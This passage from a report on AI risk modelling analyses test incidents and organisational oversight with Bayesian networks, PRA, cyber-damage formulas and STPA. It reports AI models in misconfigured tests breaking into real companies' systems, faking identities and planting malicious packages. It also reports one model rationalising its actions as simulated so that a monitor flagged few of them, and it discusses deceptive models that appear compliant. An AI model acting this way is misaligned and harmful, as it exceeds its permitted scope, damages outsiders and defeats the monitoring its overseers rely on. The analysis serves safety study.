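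Live monitoring can be much faster. OpenAI (2026) describes a test, started on 25 July, in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access. Some of the models took unauthorised actions online. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

### Why six in 141,006 is a poor rate

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and it found harm in six, or 1 in 23,501. Those runs didn't include the one from January. After finding that run, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further incidents as serious. Adding the January run to the original six gives seven in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*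 gives a third figure, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

These rates differ so much because most of the 481 million transcripts had little in common with the tests that went wrong. Casar asked Anthropic which models, periods and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and complained that the company had not fully answered. Without that information, nobody outside Anthropic can tell in how many of those runs this accident could have happened.

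Even with the right denominator, the rate would be misleading, because runs that share a set-up also share its faults. Suppose 141,000 runs come from 100 test campaigns of 1,410 runs each. One campaign has an open internet connection, and all six harmful runs occur in it. An analyst who treats the runs as independent would estimate the chance of at least one harmful run in the next campaign as

1 − (1 − 6/141,000)¹⁴¹⁰ = 0.058

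In fact only one campaign in 100 had the fault, so the best estimate of its probability is about 0.01. If the fault recurs, the developer should expect around six harmful runs instead of one. The analyst has therefore overestimated how often accidents happen and underestimated how large they are.

The number of runs also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. If the six events were independent, the true rate would probably be within a factor of three of the estimate. But they all came from one faulty campaign in 100, which is compatible with a true rate of faulty campaigns anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18. Running the 99 sound campaigns for twice as long would nearly halve the rate of harm per run without making the next campaign any safer.

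A test campaign is a better unit for the network than a single run, because one mistake in the set-up can affect every simulation in the campaign. According to Irregular, testing a new model typically takes at least thousands of simulations, and developers usually want the results within 48 to 72 hours. That deadline leaves little time to find a mistake.

### How often a model does harm when the internet is open

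Anthropic has measured how often a model does serious harm once the environment has failed, which is one of the probabilities a network needs. It simulated the faulty tests, using a task that could not be solved within the permitted scope and an automated auditor that played the part of the internet. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system.

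In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of the eight models, at 12 percent. The replication suggests that models differ a lot in their willingness to attack, although Irregular argues that the real incidents show nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour. Irregular may be right about the models' hacking skills, since the real targets were poorly protected.

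With 150 runs, chance would shift these percentages by only 6 or 7 points. The set-up is a bigger source of uncertainty. Anthropic warns that the auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning also treated something about the situation as fake, which was correct in the replication. The comparison between models is more reliable than the percentages.

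Believing it was in a simulation does not fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour, however. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility more often but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of replays.

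### The network

The network below describes one test campaign. Oversight here means how carefully the developer checks its contractor's work. Every number is invented except the last, which is Mythos 5's 82 percent, rounded.

| | Weak oversight | Strong oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of this state | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A misconfiguration leaves the internet open | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| The check before testing misses it | 0.5 | 0.05 |
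| The model then does serious harm | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Arrows run from oversight to the misconfiguration and to the check, making it a common cause of both failures, as it was for the two barriers in the nuclear example. The probability of an accident is

0.3 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.0024 + 0.000056 = 0.00246

or about one campaign in 400. A developer could reduce it by improving its oversight, by testing a better-behaved model, or both. For the better model, the table uses a probability of harm of 0.3, close to the figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1:

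| Change | Probability of an accident | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.00246 | – |
| Better-behaved model | 0.00092 | 2.7-fold |
| Strong oversight in every campaign | 0.00008 | 31-fold |
| Both | 0.00003 | 82-fold |

If an accident has happened, the probability that oversight was weak rises from 0.3 to 0.0024 / 0.00246, or 0.98. This follows almost entirely from the invented numbers, which make an accident 100 times as likely under weak oversight as under strong. An investigator who used the network to conclude that Anthropic's oversight was weak would just be repeating that assumption. The company's admission that its security work had missed third-party tests is much better evidence.

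### How much depends on the invented numbers

Halving the two failure probabilities under weak oversight, to 0.01 and 0.25, is a small change for estimates based on expert judgement. It lowers the probability of an accident to 0.00066 and reduces the benefit of strong oversight from about 31-fold to about 8-fold. The better model still reduces the probability of an accident 2.7-fold, because its probability multiplies both terms equally.

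The benefit of strong oversight depends on only two quantities. If k is how many times as likely the two failures are to occur together under weak oversight as under strong, then

reduction = 0.7 + 0.3k

where 0.3 is the share of campaigns with weak oversight. The original numbers give k = 100, and the halved ones give k = 25. Oversight and the better model are equally valuable when k is about 6.6, which is what weak oversight would produce by making each failure about 2.6 times as likely. An expert who can't choose between 0.02 and 0.01 may still be confident that weak oversight has a bigger effect than that. The network would then support putting oversight first, though not a claim that it cuts the risk 31-fold.

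The figure for the better model has a different problem. The 0.8 and the 0.3 come from single runs, but a campaign has thousands. If n runs in a misconfigured campaign reach a dead end like the one in the replication, and each does harm independently with probability q, the chance of at least one harmful run is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The better model lowers the probability of an accident from 0.8 to 0.3 if there is one such run, but only from nearly 1 to 0.97 if there are ten. The expected number of harmful runs still falls by a factor of 2.7, so there would be less damage, but the developer would have an accident almost as often. Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000 suggests that few runs get that far, but we can't tell from it how many do in a campaign with the fault.

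### One contractor, four developers

Other Irregular customers had the same problem. In OpenAI's case, as in the Opus 4.7 incident, the fictional target's name matched a real domain, and a model broke into the website. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that Meta made a similar announcement on 5 August. According to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular has confirmed that all four companies' disclosures concern the same issue.

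An analyst estimating how often contractors misconfigure a test should therefore count these four announcements as one misconfiguration, since counting four would make such mistakes look four times as common. It is harder to estimate how often developers fail to notice them. Four companies missed this one, but a customer that checked the connection and had it closed would have had nothing to announce.

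The companies didn't discover the fault independently either. After its search, Anthropic told Irregular about the fault on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. If Anthropic had not searched, the other developers might have kept using the same environment.

The shared fault also raises a question about the network's structure. If Irregular would have left the internet open whatever its customers did, the developer's oversight affects only the check. Without the arrow from oversight to the misconfiguration, the benefit of strong oversight is

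(0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) / 0.05 = 3.7

Removing one arrow cuts the benefit from 31-fold to less than 4-fold, a larger change than halving both numbers does. It also lowers the probability of weak oversight after an accident from 0.98 to 0.81.

The cause probably lies partly with the contractor, Irregular, and partly with its customers. The same fault occurred at four developers, which points to Irregular. But a customer could have prevented the misunderstanding by agreeing the set-up in writing, and Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's assumptions with its customers. Irregular also chose the fictional name that matched a real company. It normally checks that such names are unused, but the real domain was little known and the check missed it.

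Better records would help settle such questions. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that contracts cover the test a customer buys but should also cover the infrastructure it runs on. If a contractor discovers a fault three months later, it should be able to tell each customer whether their runs used the faulty configuration. An analyst could then count the campaigns that had the fault but caused no harm, which public announcements leave out.

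### Missing arrows

The network treats the model's behaviour as unrelated to the organisation, but Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 shows that the organisation's choices affect it. The company trained one version with exercises that made a task impossible and rewarded the model for accepting failure, and another without them, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

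Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, it scored models from 1 to 10 on how far they twisted evidence to justify their actions, where 1 is best. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged 2.8. Part of the 0.8 in the network may therefore come from a product decision. A fuller model would include an arrow from the developer's priorities to the model's behaviour.

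Another arrow may run from the model to the monitoring. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning from the monitor, the share rose to about 50 percent. A model's habit of explaining away evidence can therefore be a common cause that makes the model more likely to do harm and the monitor more likely to miss it.

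This matters for the live monitoring that Anthropic now requires from outside testers, but not for the check in the network, which takes place before any run begins. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built them after learning about the first three.

The other new rules for testers correspond to variables already in the network:

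- Testers must verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, which makes it less likely that an open connection goes unnoticed.
- They should confirm that each task has a solution, so that fewer runs reach a dead end.
- Their prompts must define what is in scope and give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of describing the environment.

Anthropic's replays suggest that clear limits work but may become less effective as a run goes on. Opus 4.7 touched the real company in about 69 percent of replays without a note forbidding access, and in none with the note. With Mythos 5, a reminder of the scope stopped the attack 90 percent of the time if it came right before the next action, but only 40 percent if it came three turns earlier. The seven harmful runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so stating a limit once at the start may not be enough.

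### Filters left off for eleven months

The per-campaign network suits a fault that matters for a few days, but Anthropic also had a latent weakness that lasted most of a year. Since May 2025, it has released models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026, these filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many of the vendors had no screening that would have stopped someone seeking help with a weapon.

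A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that could have revealed they were off. Suppose staff would have a 0.25 probability of finding such a fault in any month with normal logs, and 0.05 without them. The fault would last 4 months on average with logs and 20 months without, so an attacker would have five times as long to exploit it.

Anthropic later used a model to search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the others and found no clearly concerning misuse.

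This is reassuring, but the relevant sample is the 50,000 people, not the 133 million exchanges. Even if the search would have caught every attempt, finding none among 50,000 people is compatible with a rate of about 1 in 17,000, so another group of the same size could include three people seeking such help.

Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in its first Risk Report, published in February while the filters were still off. It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low". It also now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about, which is a sound inference if the same weak oversight allows several faults.

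The same platforms had another fault. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few vendors' contractors had obtained an access key and were using its models for unassigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it but, as with the misconfigured tests, it found out through information from outside the company.

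## Published risk models of AI and the place they give the organisation

In the network for Anthropic's tests, the developer's oversight affected the result more than the choice of AI model did. Three proposals from 2025 for calculating AI risk differ widely in how easily they could include such a variable. One adapts PRA to general-purpose AI, another estimates the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the third multiplies the risk by a score for how well technology, people and organisation fit together. None of them includes a numerical value for a developer's oversight, culture or staffing.

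### PRA for AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, provide their method as a spreadsheet for developers, evaluators and regulators. It is an early version, still in user testing. Assessors work through a list of aspects in four groups: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its affordances (the settings and surroundings that let it act, such as tools and access rights), and the parts of society and nature that it could harm. For each aspect, they do the following:

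1. Imagine the aspect at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible.
2. Write out a chain of events that leads to the harm.
3. Grade the severity from 1 (marginal) to 6 (globally catastrophic).
4. Grade the likelihood from 0 to 8.
5. Look up the two grades in a table, which gives a risk level from 0 to 9.

To grade the likelihood, assessors split the chain into steps. A simple version is

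P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability) × P(harm | misuse)

Evidence for each step can come from tests, monitoring, theory or expert judgement. For instance, if testers get past a safety filter in 30 percent of attempts, an assessor can use that figure as partial evidence for the step in which a criminal gets past it.

The likelihood grades are wide bands because there is little data on new kinds of harm. The top band runs from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10, and the bottom one covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. Members of a team choose their bands separately, compare reasons where their choices differ widely, and take the highest estimate that remains.

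Taking the highest estimate guards against complacency, but it makes the result depend on team size. Suppose each assessor has a 20 percent chance of choosing too high a band, and discussion doesn't correct the mistake. A team of two will then overstate the likelihood 36 percent of the time, and a team of six 74 percent of the time. A regulator comparing two developers would need assessment teams of similar size. Pessimism also causes problems, as NASA found during Apollo.

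### Where oversight would enter

Wisakanto and colleagues' list describes the AI system and its surroundings, but not the company that runs it. The items closest to organisational factors are affordances such as the release process and access control. Wisakanto and colleagues also mention failure rates of human oversight as evidence for a likelihood. For example, if reviewers miss 10 percent of dangerous outputs, an assessor could include that rate, but the method has no variable for the understaffing that might explain it.

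They criticise existing AI standards from the US agency NIST and the international body ISO for concentrating on organisational processes and controls without quantifying risk. A company that used these standards alongside the risk model would have a description of its processes and an estimate of its risk, but no calculation connecting the two.

That connection matters most when the technical safeguards are good. Suppose a developer's safety filter is switched off on 5 percent of its platforms because nobody checked, much as Anthropic's filters were on its contractors' platforms. If attackers get past a working filter 30 percent of the time, the overall probability that they succeed is

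0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.335

which is only slightly worse than the test result. Now let engineers improve the filter until attackers get past it 1 percent of the time. The overall figure is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595

or six times what the testers measured. About 84 percent of the remaining risk comes from the platforms without a filter, and more tests of the working filter wouldn't reveal it.

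An analyst could also make oversight a common cause of several scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for groups of related scenarios, and a single oversight variable could have arrows to all the scenarios in a group. Without this variable, the method's report card could be misleading, because it shows only the highest risk level in each group of aspects. Ten independent scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, have a combined probability of about 1 in 100, but the card would show the level for 1 in 1,000. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

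The bands are also so wide that even an organisational effect as large as the doubling in the WPAM case study would usually leave the grade unchanged. If a probability is equally likely to lie anywhere in a tenfold band, on a logarithmic scale, doubling it moves it into the next band only 30 percent of the time. A manager therefore couldn't use the grades to decide whether to hire more reviewers.

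Culture and resourcing can also distort the assessment. A thorough assessment takes much time and expertise, and the method offers shallower versions for organisations that have less of either. A rushed developer would probably find fewer scenarios, so it could report a lower maximum risk. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors with the wrong incentives could seriously degrade the estimates. A company with poor oversight might therefore report a lower risk than one that searches thoroughly for problems.

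### Nine models of cyberattacks

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a risk model needs causal paths from hazard to harm and an estimate of each path's likelihood and severity. It treats an AI model's capabilities as an input to those estimates. A high score on a hacking test doesn't show how many criminals will use the AI model or how much damage they will do.

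Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this into a procedure. Most of both groups work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Their formula multiplies the frequency of attacks, the probability of success and the harm:

expected yearly damage = N × A × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) × D

Here N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, and D is the damage from a successful attack. Each p is the probability that the attacker succeeds at one step, given success at the steps before it.

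The team built nine such models, each for a different combination of attacker, target and method. In one, a moderately skilled criminal group attacks a small business with ransomware. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and include getting into the network, gaining higher access rights and moving to other machines.

The modellers first estimated every factor for attackers who don't use AI. They then asked experts how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. The benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which contains real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Finally, the modellers used a computer to draw values from the experts' ranges many times and produce a range for the yearly damage.

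Nine cybersecurity specialists gave estimates for the ransomware model, using the IDEA protocol. Because this cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, the team did it for only one of the nine risk models. The team also tried using language models in place of specialists. The language models' probabilities were reasonably close to the specialists', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were more conservative.

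In the ransomware model, better AI increased both the expected damage and the uncertainty about it. Without AI, gaining higher access rights was a bigger obstacle to attackers than moving between machines, but with the best AI of late 2025 the reverse was true. A defender could use such a result, if it is right, to decide which step to make harder. The team has not yet compared its models with real incidents, and it assumes that defences stay the same while attackers improve.

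### Accidents without an attacker

Every factor in the formula describes attackers, their targets or the damage. In the Hugging Face breach and the Anthropic incidents, no criminal was using the AI models, and the harm came from the developers' own tests. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control over AI systems too, which would include such accidents, but so far they are taking a more qualitative approach to that risk.

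The formula could handle these accidents if the analyst counted test campaigns instead of attackers. The invented probabilities in the network for Anthropic's tests give a 0.00246 probability of an accident per campaign, or 0.00008 with strong oversight throughout. A developer that ran 200 campaigns a year would then expect an accident about every two years, or about every 60 years with strong oversight. The analyst could multiply the expected number of accidents per year by the average damage, then compare this yearly loss with the cost of the oversight.

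Organisational factors also affect the risk from criminals. The experts' question assumes that the attacker already has the AI model, but a developer can influence who gets to use its dangerous abilities. If a is the share of attackers who do, the expected damage is roughly

R = a × R_AI + (1 − a) × R₀

where R_AI is the damage if every attacker has the AI's help and R₀ is the damage if none does. Suppose these are $40 million and $10 million. If a developer's safeguards stop all but 10 percent of attackers, the expected damage is $13 million. If weak safeguards let half of them through, it is $25 million. The value of a could depend on oversight (whether anyone checks that the filters are on), staffing (how quickly people investigate suspicious accounts) and culture (whether employees protect their passwords).

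### Treating the factors as independent

When the modellers combine the experts' estimates, they assume that the factors are independent. This can make the damage look too small. Imagine two equally likely futures. In one, AI helps criminals little, and they make 100 attacks with a 1 percent chance of success. In the other, it helps them a lot, and they make 1,000 attacks with a 10 percent chance. The average number of successful attacks is

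(100 × 0.01 + 1,000 × 0.10) / 2 = 50.5

An analyst who averages each factor separately gets 550 attacks and a 5.5 percent chance of success, which gives only 30 successful attacks.

A developer's weak oversight could link the factors in the same way, by letting more criminals use the model and by leaving it more likely to help them. Treating the factors as independent would then understate the risk, as it did for the two barriers under shared oversight. Touzet and colleagues criticise published work on risk quantification for neglecting dependencies, but their own nine models don't yet meet that standard. They could add dependencies with copulas, functions that describe how strongly variables move together. But the experts would have to estimate more parameters, and the team isn't sure that poor estimates would be better than none.

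### Many narrow questions or one direct question

The cyber models have prompted a dispute about whether it is worth splitting a risk into so many parts. One critic would instead show the experts everything known about a new AI model and ask how much damage it will do in a year. Benchmark scores are only a small part of what experts may know about the model.

The critic also objects that the formula leaves out considerations that could change the answer completely. If an attack turns out to be very profitable, far more criminals will try it. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software. An expert can allow for all of this when answering the direct question, but not when estimating the success of one step against one target.

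The modellers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to think about. They point to studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which splitting up a question led to better estimates, but acknowledge that this may not hold for cyberattacks. They also worry that experts who answer a broad question may be picturing quite different attacks. A single total also doesn't show where the risk comes from, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

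The modellers also mentioned that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The critic replied convincingly that if experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine, and the modeller settles that dispute by choosing the formula. The modellers responded that the experts may have had different scenarios in mind, which is possible but would need checking.

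Experience with nuclear power gives some support for splitting risks up. In 1975, the first full probabilistic study of US reactors found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic ones regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident four years later began with such minor failures. But the critic thinks that estimating risk relies much more on modelling for a reactor than for a cyberattack.

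Splitting a risk into steps can also multiply errors. If experts overestimate each of seven steps by 20 percent, the product is about 3.6 times the true value. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but a shared overestimate of AI's hacking ability would raise every estimate.

Narrow questions are hard to avoid when modelling organisational factors, because an estimate of total yearly damage doesn't show a company whether to add a second reviewer. But the critic's point about missing considerations applies here too, since an analyst could easily forget, for example, that a lone operator in a test car pays less attention.

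Asking experts both the narrow questions and the direct question would make sense, and the modellers plan to do so. If the narrow questions produce an estimate of $10 million a year and the direct question produces one of $100 million, the experts can say what the formula has left out. Separate groups should answer the two kinds of question so that neither answer influences the other.

### A multiplier for the whole system

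Flehmig and colleagues put the organisation directly into the definition of risk. They add a variable called socio-technical alignment, or STA, to the usual list of scenarios, likelihoods and consequences:

R = STA × { ⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩ }

STA is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, lower values reduce it, and higher values increase it. STA depends on three parts: technical (for example, whether developers explain the system's limits), human (the operators' competence and trust in the system) and organisational (safety culture and the quality of training). An organisation that puts speed before safety would have a higher STA. The organisational part mainly describes the deployer. A developer's staffing or oversight would affect STA only by changing what the developer tells the operators.

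Flehmig and colleagues apply the idea to the hydrogen station, comparing a basic design with one that adds a monitor for the AI warning system and a check on its input data. They argue that the additions could increase the risk, because a poorly explained monitor could confuse operators, and disagreements between the AI, the monitor and the staff would require new procedures and training. A conventional analysis would usually conclude that the additions make the station safer. The comparison is entirely qualitative and assigns no value to STA.

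The warning is sound, but an ordinary event tree can express it. Suppose the AI misses 10 percent of dangerous leaks, trained operators fail to act on 5 percent of its warnings, and the automatic shutdown fails 1 percent of the time. The probability of an accident, given a dangerous leak, is

(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) × 0.01 = 0.00145

If the monitor halves the AI's misses but confuses operators so much that they fail to act on 12 percent of warnings, the result is

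(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.12) × 0.01 = 0.00164

so the extra safeguard has made an accident 13 percent more likely.

The same tree shows two problems with the multiplier. The first is that STA lets it at most double the calculated risk, but organisational failings can have a larger effect. If untrained operators fail to act on 30 percent of warnings in the basic design, the probability of an accident rises to 0.0037, about 2.6 times the original. In the offshore method BORA, three slightly poor grades tripled the calculated leak frequency. The second problem is that STA sets no matching limit on reductions, so a company could claim a multiplier of 0.1 for its excellent culture and cut its calculated risk tenfold.

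A multiplier would also change every scenario by the same factor. In the example, poor training makes accidents after a warning six times as likely but has no effect on accidents where the AI gave no warning. With one multiplier for both, the station's managers couldn't tell that better training would reduce only the first kind. Flehmig and colleagues do define the × sign as "interaction", and they discuss effects on particular events in the hydrogen case. But to calculate with it, an analyst would need to know how STA changes each event, and a conditional probability table would represent that better.

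The value of STA is also uncertain because the paper doesn't specify how to combine its three parts. It requires all three to be good before STA can fall below 1. Suppose the parts use the same scale, and a deployer scores 0.5 for technology, 0.5 for people and 1.4 for organisation. The average is 0.8 and the product is 0.35. Both are below 1 despite the deployer's poor organisation, so neither method meets the requirement. Taking the worst score, 1.4, would meet it, but then better training for operators wouldn't lower the calculated risk until the organisation improved. The paper acknowledges that suitable data may be hard to obtain, that nobody knows how to weight the parts, and that its case study doesn't validate the variable.

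They also accept that the traditional equation can include these influences indirectly, through the likelihoods, but worry that analysts will overlook them. That worry is a good reason to put training and safety culture on an analyst's checklist, but a weaker reason to add a multiplier, because an analyst could then count poor training twice if the likelihoods already reflect it.

Flehmig and colleagues reviewed standards, textbooks and recent research and found no method that included organisational factors in its mathematical expression of risk. This is too strong for older industries, where WPAM, BORA and Risk_OMT all adjust probabilities for the state of the organisation. It may well be right for AI, but they describe their review as targeted rather than exhaustive, so they may have missed a published model that gives numerical weight to a developer's organisation.

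## Control-structure analysis as an alternative to probabilities

Some safety engineers object to including organisations in probability models because they think such models misrepresent how organisations cause accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the best-known alternative, which does not require probabilities. It consists of an accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and a method for finding hazards with it, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis).

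### Accidents as failures of control

STAMP treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety constraints, whether or not any part has broken. One constraint might be that a developer never gives an AI model more access than its safeguards can handle. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, enforces the constraint by sending commands to a process and using feedback to check the result.

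Controllers choose commands using a process model, which is their information about the state of the process. If that information is wrong, a sensible manager can give a dangerous order. Feedback can also be missing, as in the Tempe crash, where Uber's software delayed braking as programmed but didn't alert the operator.

Controllers form a hierarchy in which a regulator sets rules for a company, managers direct engineers, and engineers give tasks to an AI system. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies STPA to public bodies' algorithmic tools and puts organisations and technical processes in the same diagram. An analyst can therefore ask the same questions about a manager's order as about a software command.

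### The four steps of STPA

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply STPA to an AI coding agent working inside a typical developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. The four steps are:

1. List the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the company refuses to accept, such as losing control of its own code. A hazard is a state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as safeguards too weak for the model.
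2. Draw the control structure. In this case it contains the safety team, the software engineers, the agent and the code, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each command, the analyst asks whether it could cause a hazard if someone fails to give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
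4. Find causal scenarios that explain why a controller would act unsafely, or why a correct command would have no effect.

One unsafe control action is a shutdown order that comes after the agent has done damage. The approval procedure may be slow, or the alert may sit in a queue. Safety staff may assume that another team is dealing with the problem, or hesitate because stopping the agent would count against them. Carlucci and colleagues derived about 250 such scenarios from seven commands and grouped them into 35 types.

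### Losing control over AI

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use control-structure analysis to organise the ways people could lose control over AI. They study one simple control loop, where people supervise a process that contains an AI system. They group the causes of losing control by part of the loop: the people, the process, the channel that carries commands and the channel that returns feedback.

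Several of the causes on the human side are organisational:

- The safety constraints are missing or too vague to apply, or have gone out of date.
- Managers know that they should take the system offline, but their revenue, services or reputations depend on it.
- The organisation relaxes its constraints after a quiet period, which it wrongly takes as proof that they were unnecessary.
- People decide too slowly to control a system that acts much faster than they do.

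The supervisors may also misunderstand the AI. They may underestimate its abilities and choose safeguards meant for a weaker system, or overestimate them and rely on it for work it can't do.

Barrett and colleagues test their list on an invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages. The agency's staff might leave a failing agent running, make an unnecessary update that causes new errors, act too late, or put the agent back into service too soon. Slow approval of updates could also give plotters time to switch to new code words. The exercise shows that the list helps an analyst think of scenarios, but an invented case can't show which of them happen in practice.

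### The decision to deploy

Deploying an AI system is one of the commands in the study, but Barrett and colleagues explain its failures only through the AI, for example a deceptive model that appears compliant. They exclude management layers above the supervisors. The table below lists the four unsafe forms of the decision to deploy and adds organisational reasons for them. The two studies give most of these reasons for other commands.

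| Unsafe form | Example | Organisational reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given when needed | The developer holds back a corrected model while a flawed one stays in use | Approval is slow, and each team thinks another is responsible |
| Given when unsafe | The developer deploys a model that its safeguards can't handle | The safety rules are vague, and waiting costs revenue |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The developer deploys a model before adjusting its monitors to it | The rules allow temporary deployment before a full audit |
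| Applied for too long | The developer keeps a model in use after serious warnings | Customers depend on it, and nobody has clear authority to withdraw it |

A risk model that starts with a flawed release would leave out the first row. A company that reacted to an accident by adding approval steps to every deployment might prevent some premature releases, but it would also take longer to replace a dangerous model.

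Carlucci and colleagues searched developers' published policies and current law for who has the authority to deploy and withdraw models. They found a senior safety officer who may approve temporary deployment before a full audit, but no named person who may pause a model when confidence in it drops. Their description of this as a power to expand deployment without a matching power to contract it is slightly too strong, because the safety officer in their own table can also restrict deployment when deciding whether to scale up. The gap is in who can act quickly once a model is in use. Companies may have settled this privately, though OpenAI had to clarify who could stop a run after the Hugging Face breach.

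### Accidents in which every part works

Kroll and colleagues argue that many accidents happen while everything in a system works as intended, so multiplying the failure probabilities of individual parts misses much of the risk. They add that those probabilities often come from the manufacturer and assume proper maintenance.

This is a good objection to a fault tree that lists only broken parts. But an analyst can assign a probability to any event, including one the system was designed to produce. Uber's analysts could have added "the operator gets no alert during the braking delay" to a tree and estimated how often the operator would then react too late. They would first have had to notice the problem, and asking what feedback each controller receives is a good way to do that. The objection applies more to how analysts find scenarios than to how they calculate the risk.

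### Whether culture can have a failure rate

Safety culture can't be given a failure rate as a pump can, because it isn't a part that works or breaks. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes Leveson's view that models built from events represent bad management and flawed safety culture poorly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) makes a similar argument about AI. Culture, incentives and competition affect many parts of a system at once and feed back on each other, so an analyst who demands a direct path from each factor to a particular failure will leave these factors out.

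The networks in earlier sections need the failure rate of a barrier in organisations with good and bad cultures, which an analyst could in principle measure, rather than a failure rate for culture itself. Organisations can differ greatly in safety. Reason (1997) reports that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 between airlines, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million, although they flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. Culture may explain part of that range, but so may money, airports and weather. Because crashes are rare, luck also has a large effect on which airlines rank best and worst.

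The point about feedback is harder to answer with an ordinary Bayesian network, which can't contain loops. System dynamics models can represent feedback loops, and Leveson has proposed using them to model common flaws in safety culture. She therefore accepts mathematical models of organisations, although these simulations don't have to produce an accident probability.

### False confidence and the need to rank

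Kroll and colleagues also warn that a small calculated probability gives managers a false sense of control, so they ignore the risk. NASA's estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of booster failure is an example. However, NASA's later, more realistic estimate was also a probability, and it came from a fuller analysis. A long list of hazards can also reassure people if they assume it is complete.

Carlucci and colleagues refuse to rank their hazards. They argue that there is no established way to split loss of control into measurable steps, that no such catastrophe has ever happened, and that tests of how models tend to behave are too immature. The lack of a past catastrophe isn't decisive, since risk analysts developed PRA for accidents with little or no record. Anthropic's replays of its faulty tests also suggest that some tendencies can be measured, at least roughly. But Carlucci and colleagues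 had only public documents, and they leave ranking to analysts with access to a developer's incident and monitoring records, so their objection is mainly to estimates without data.

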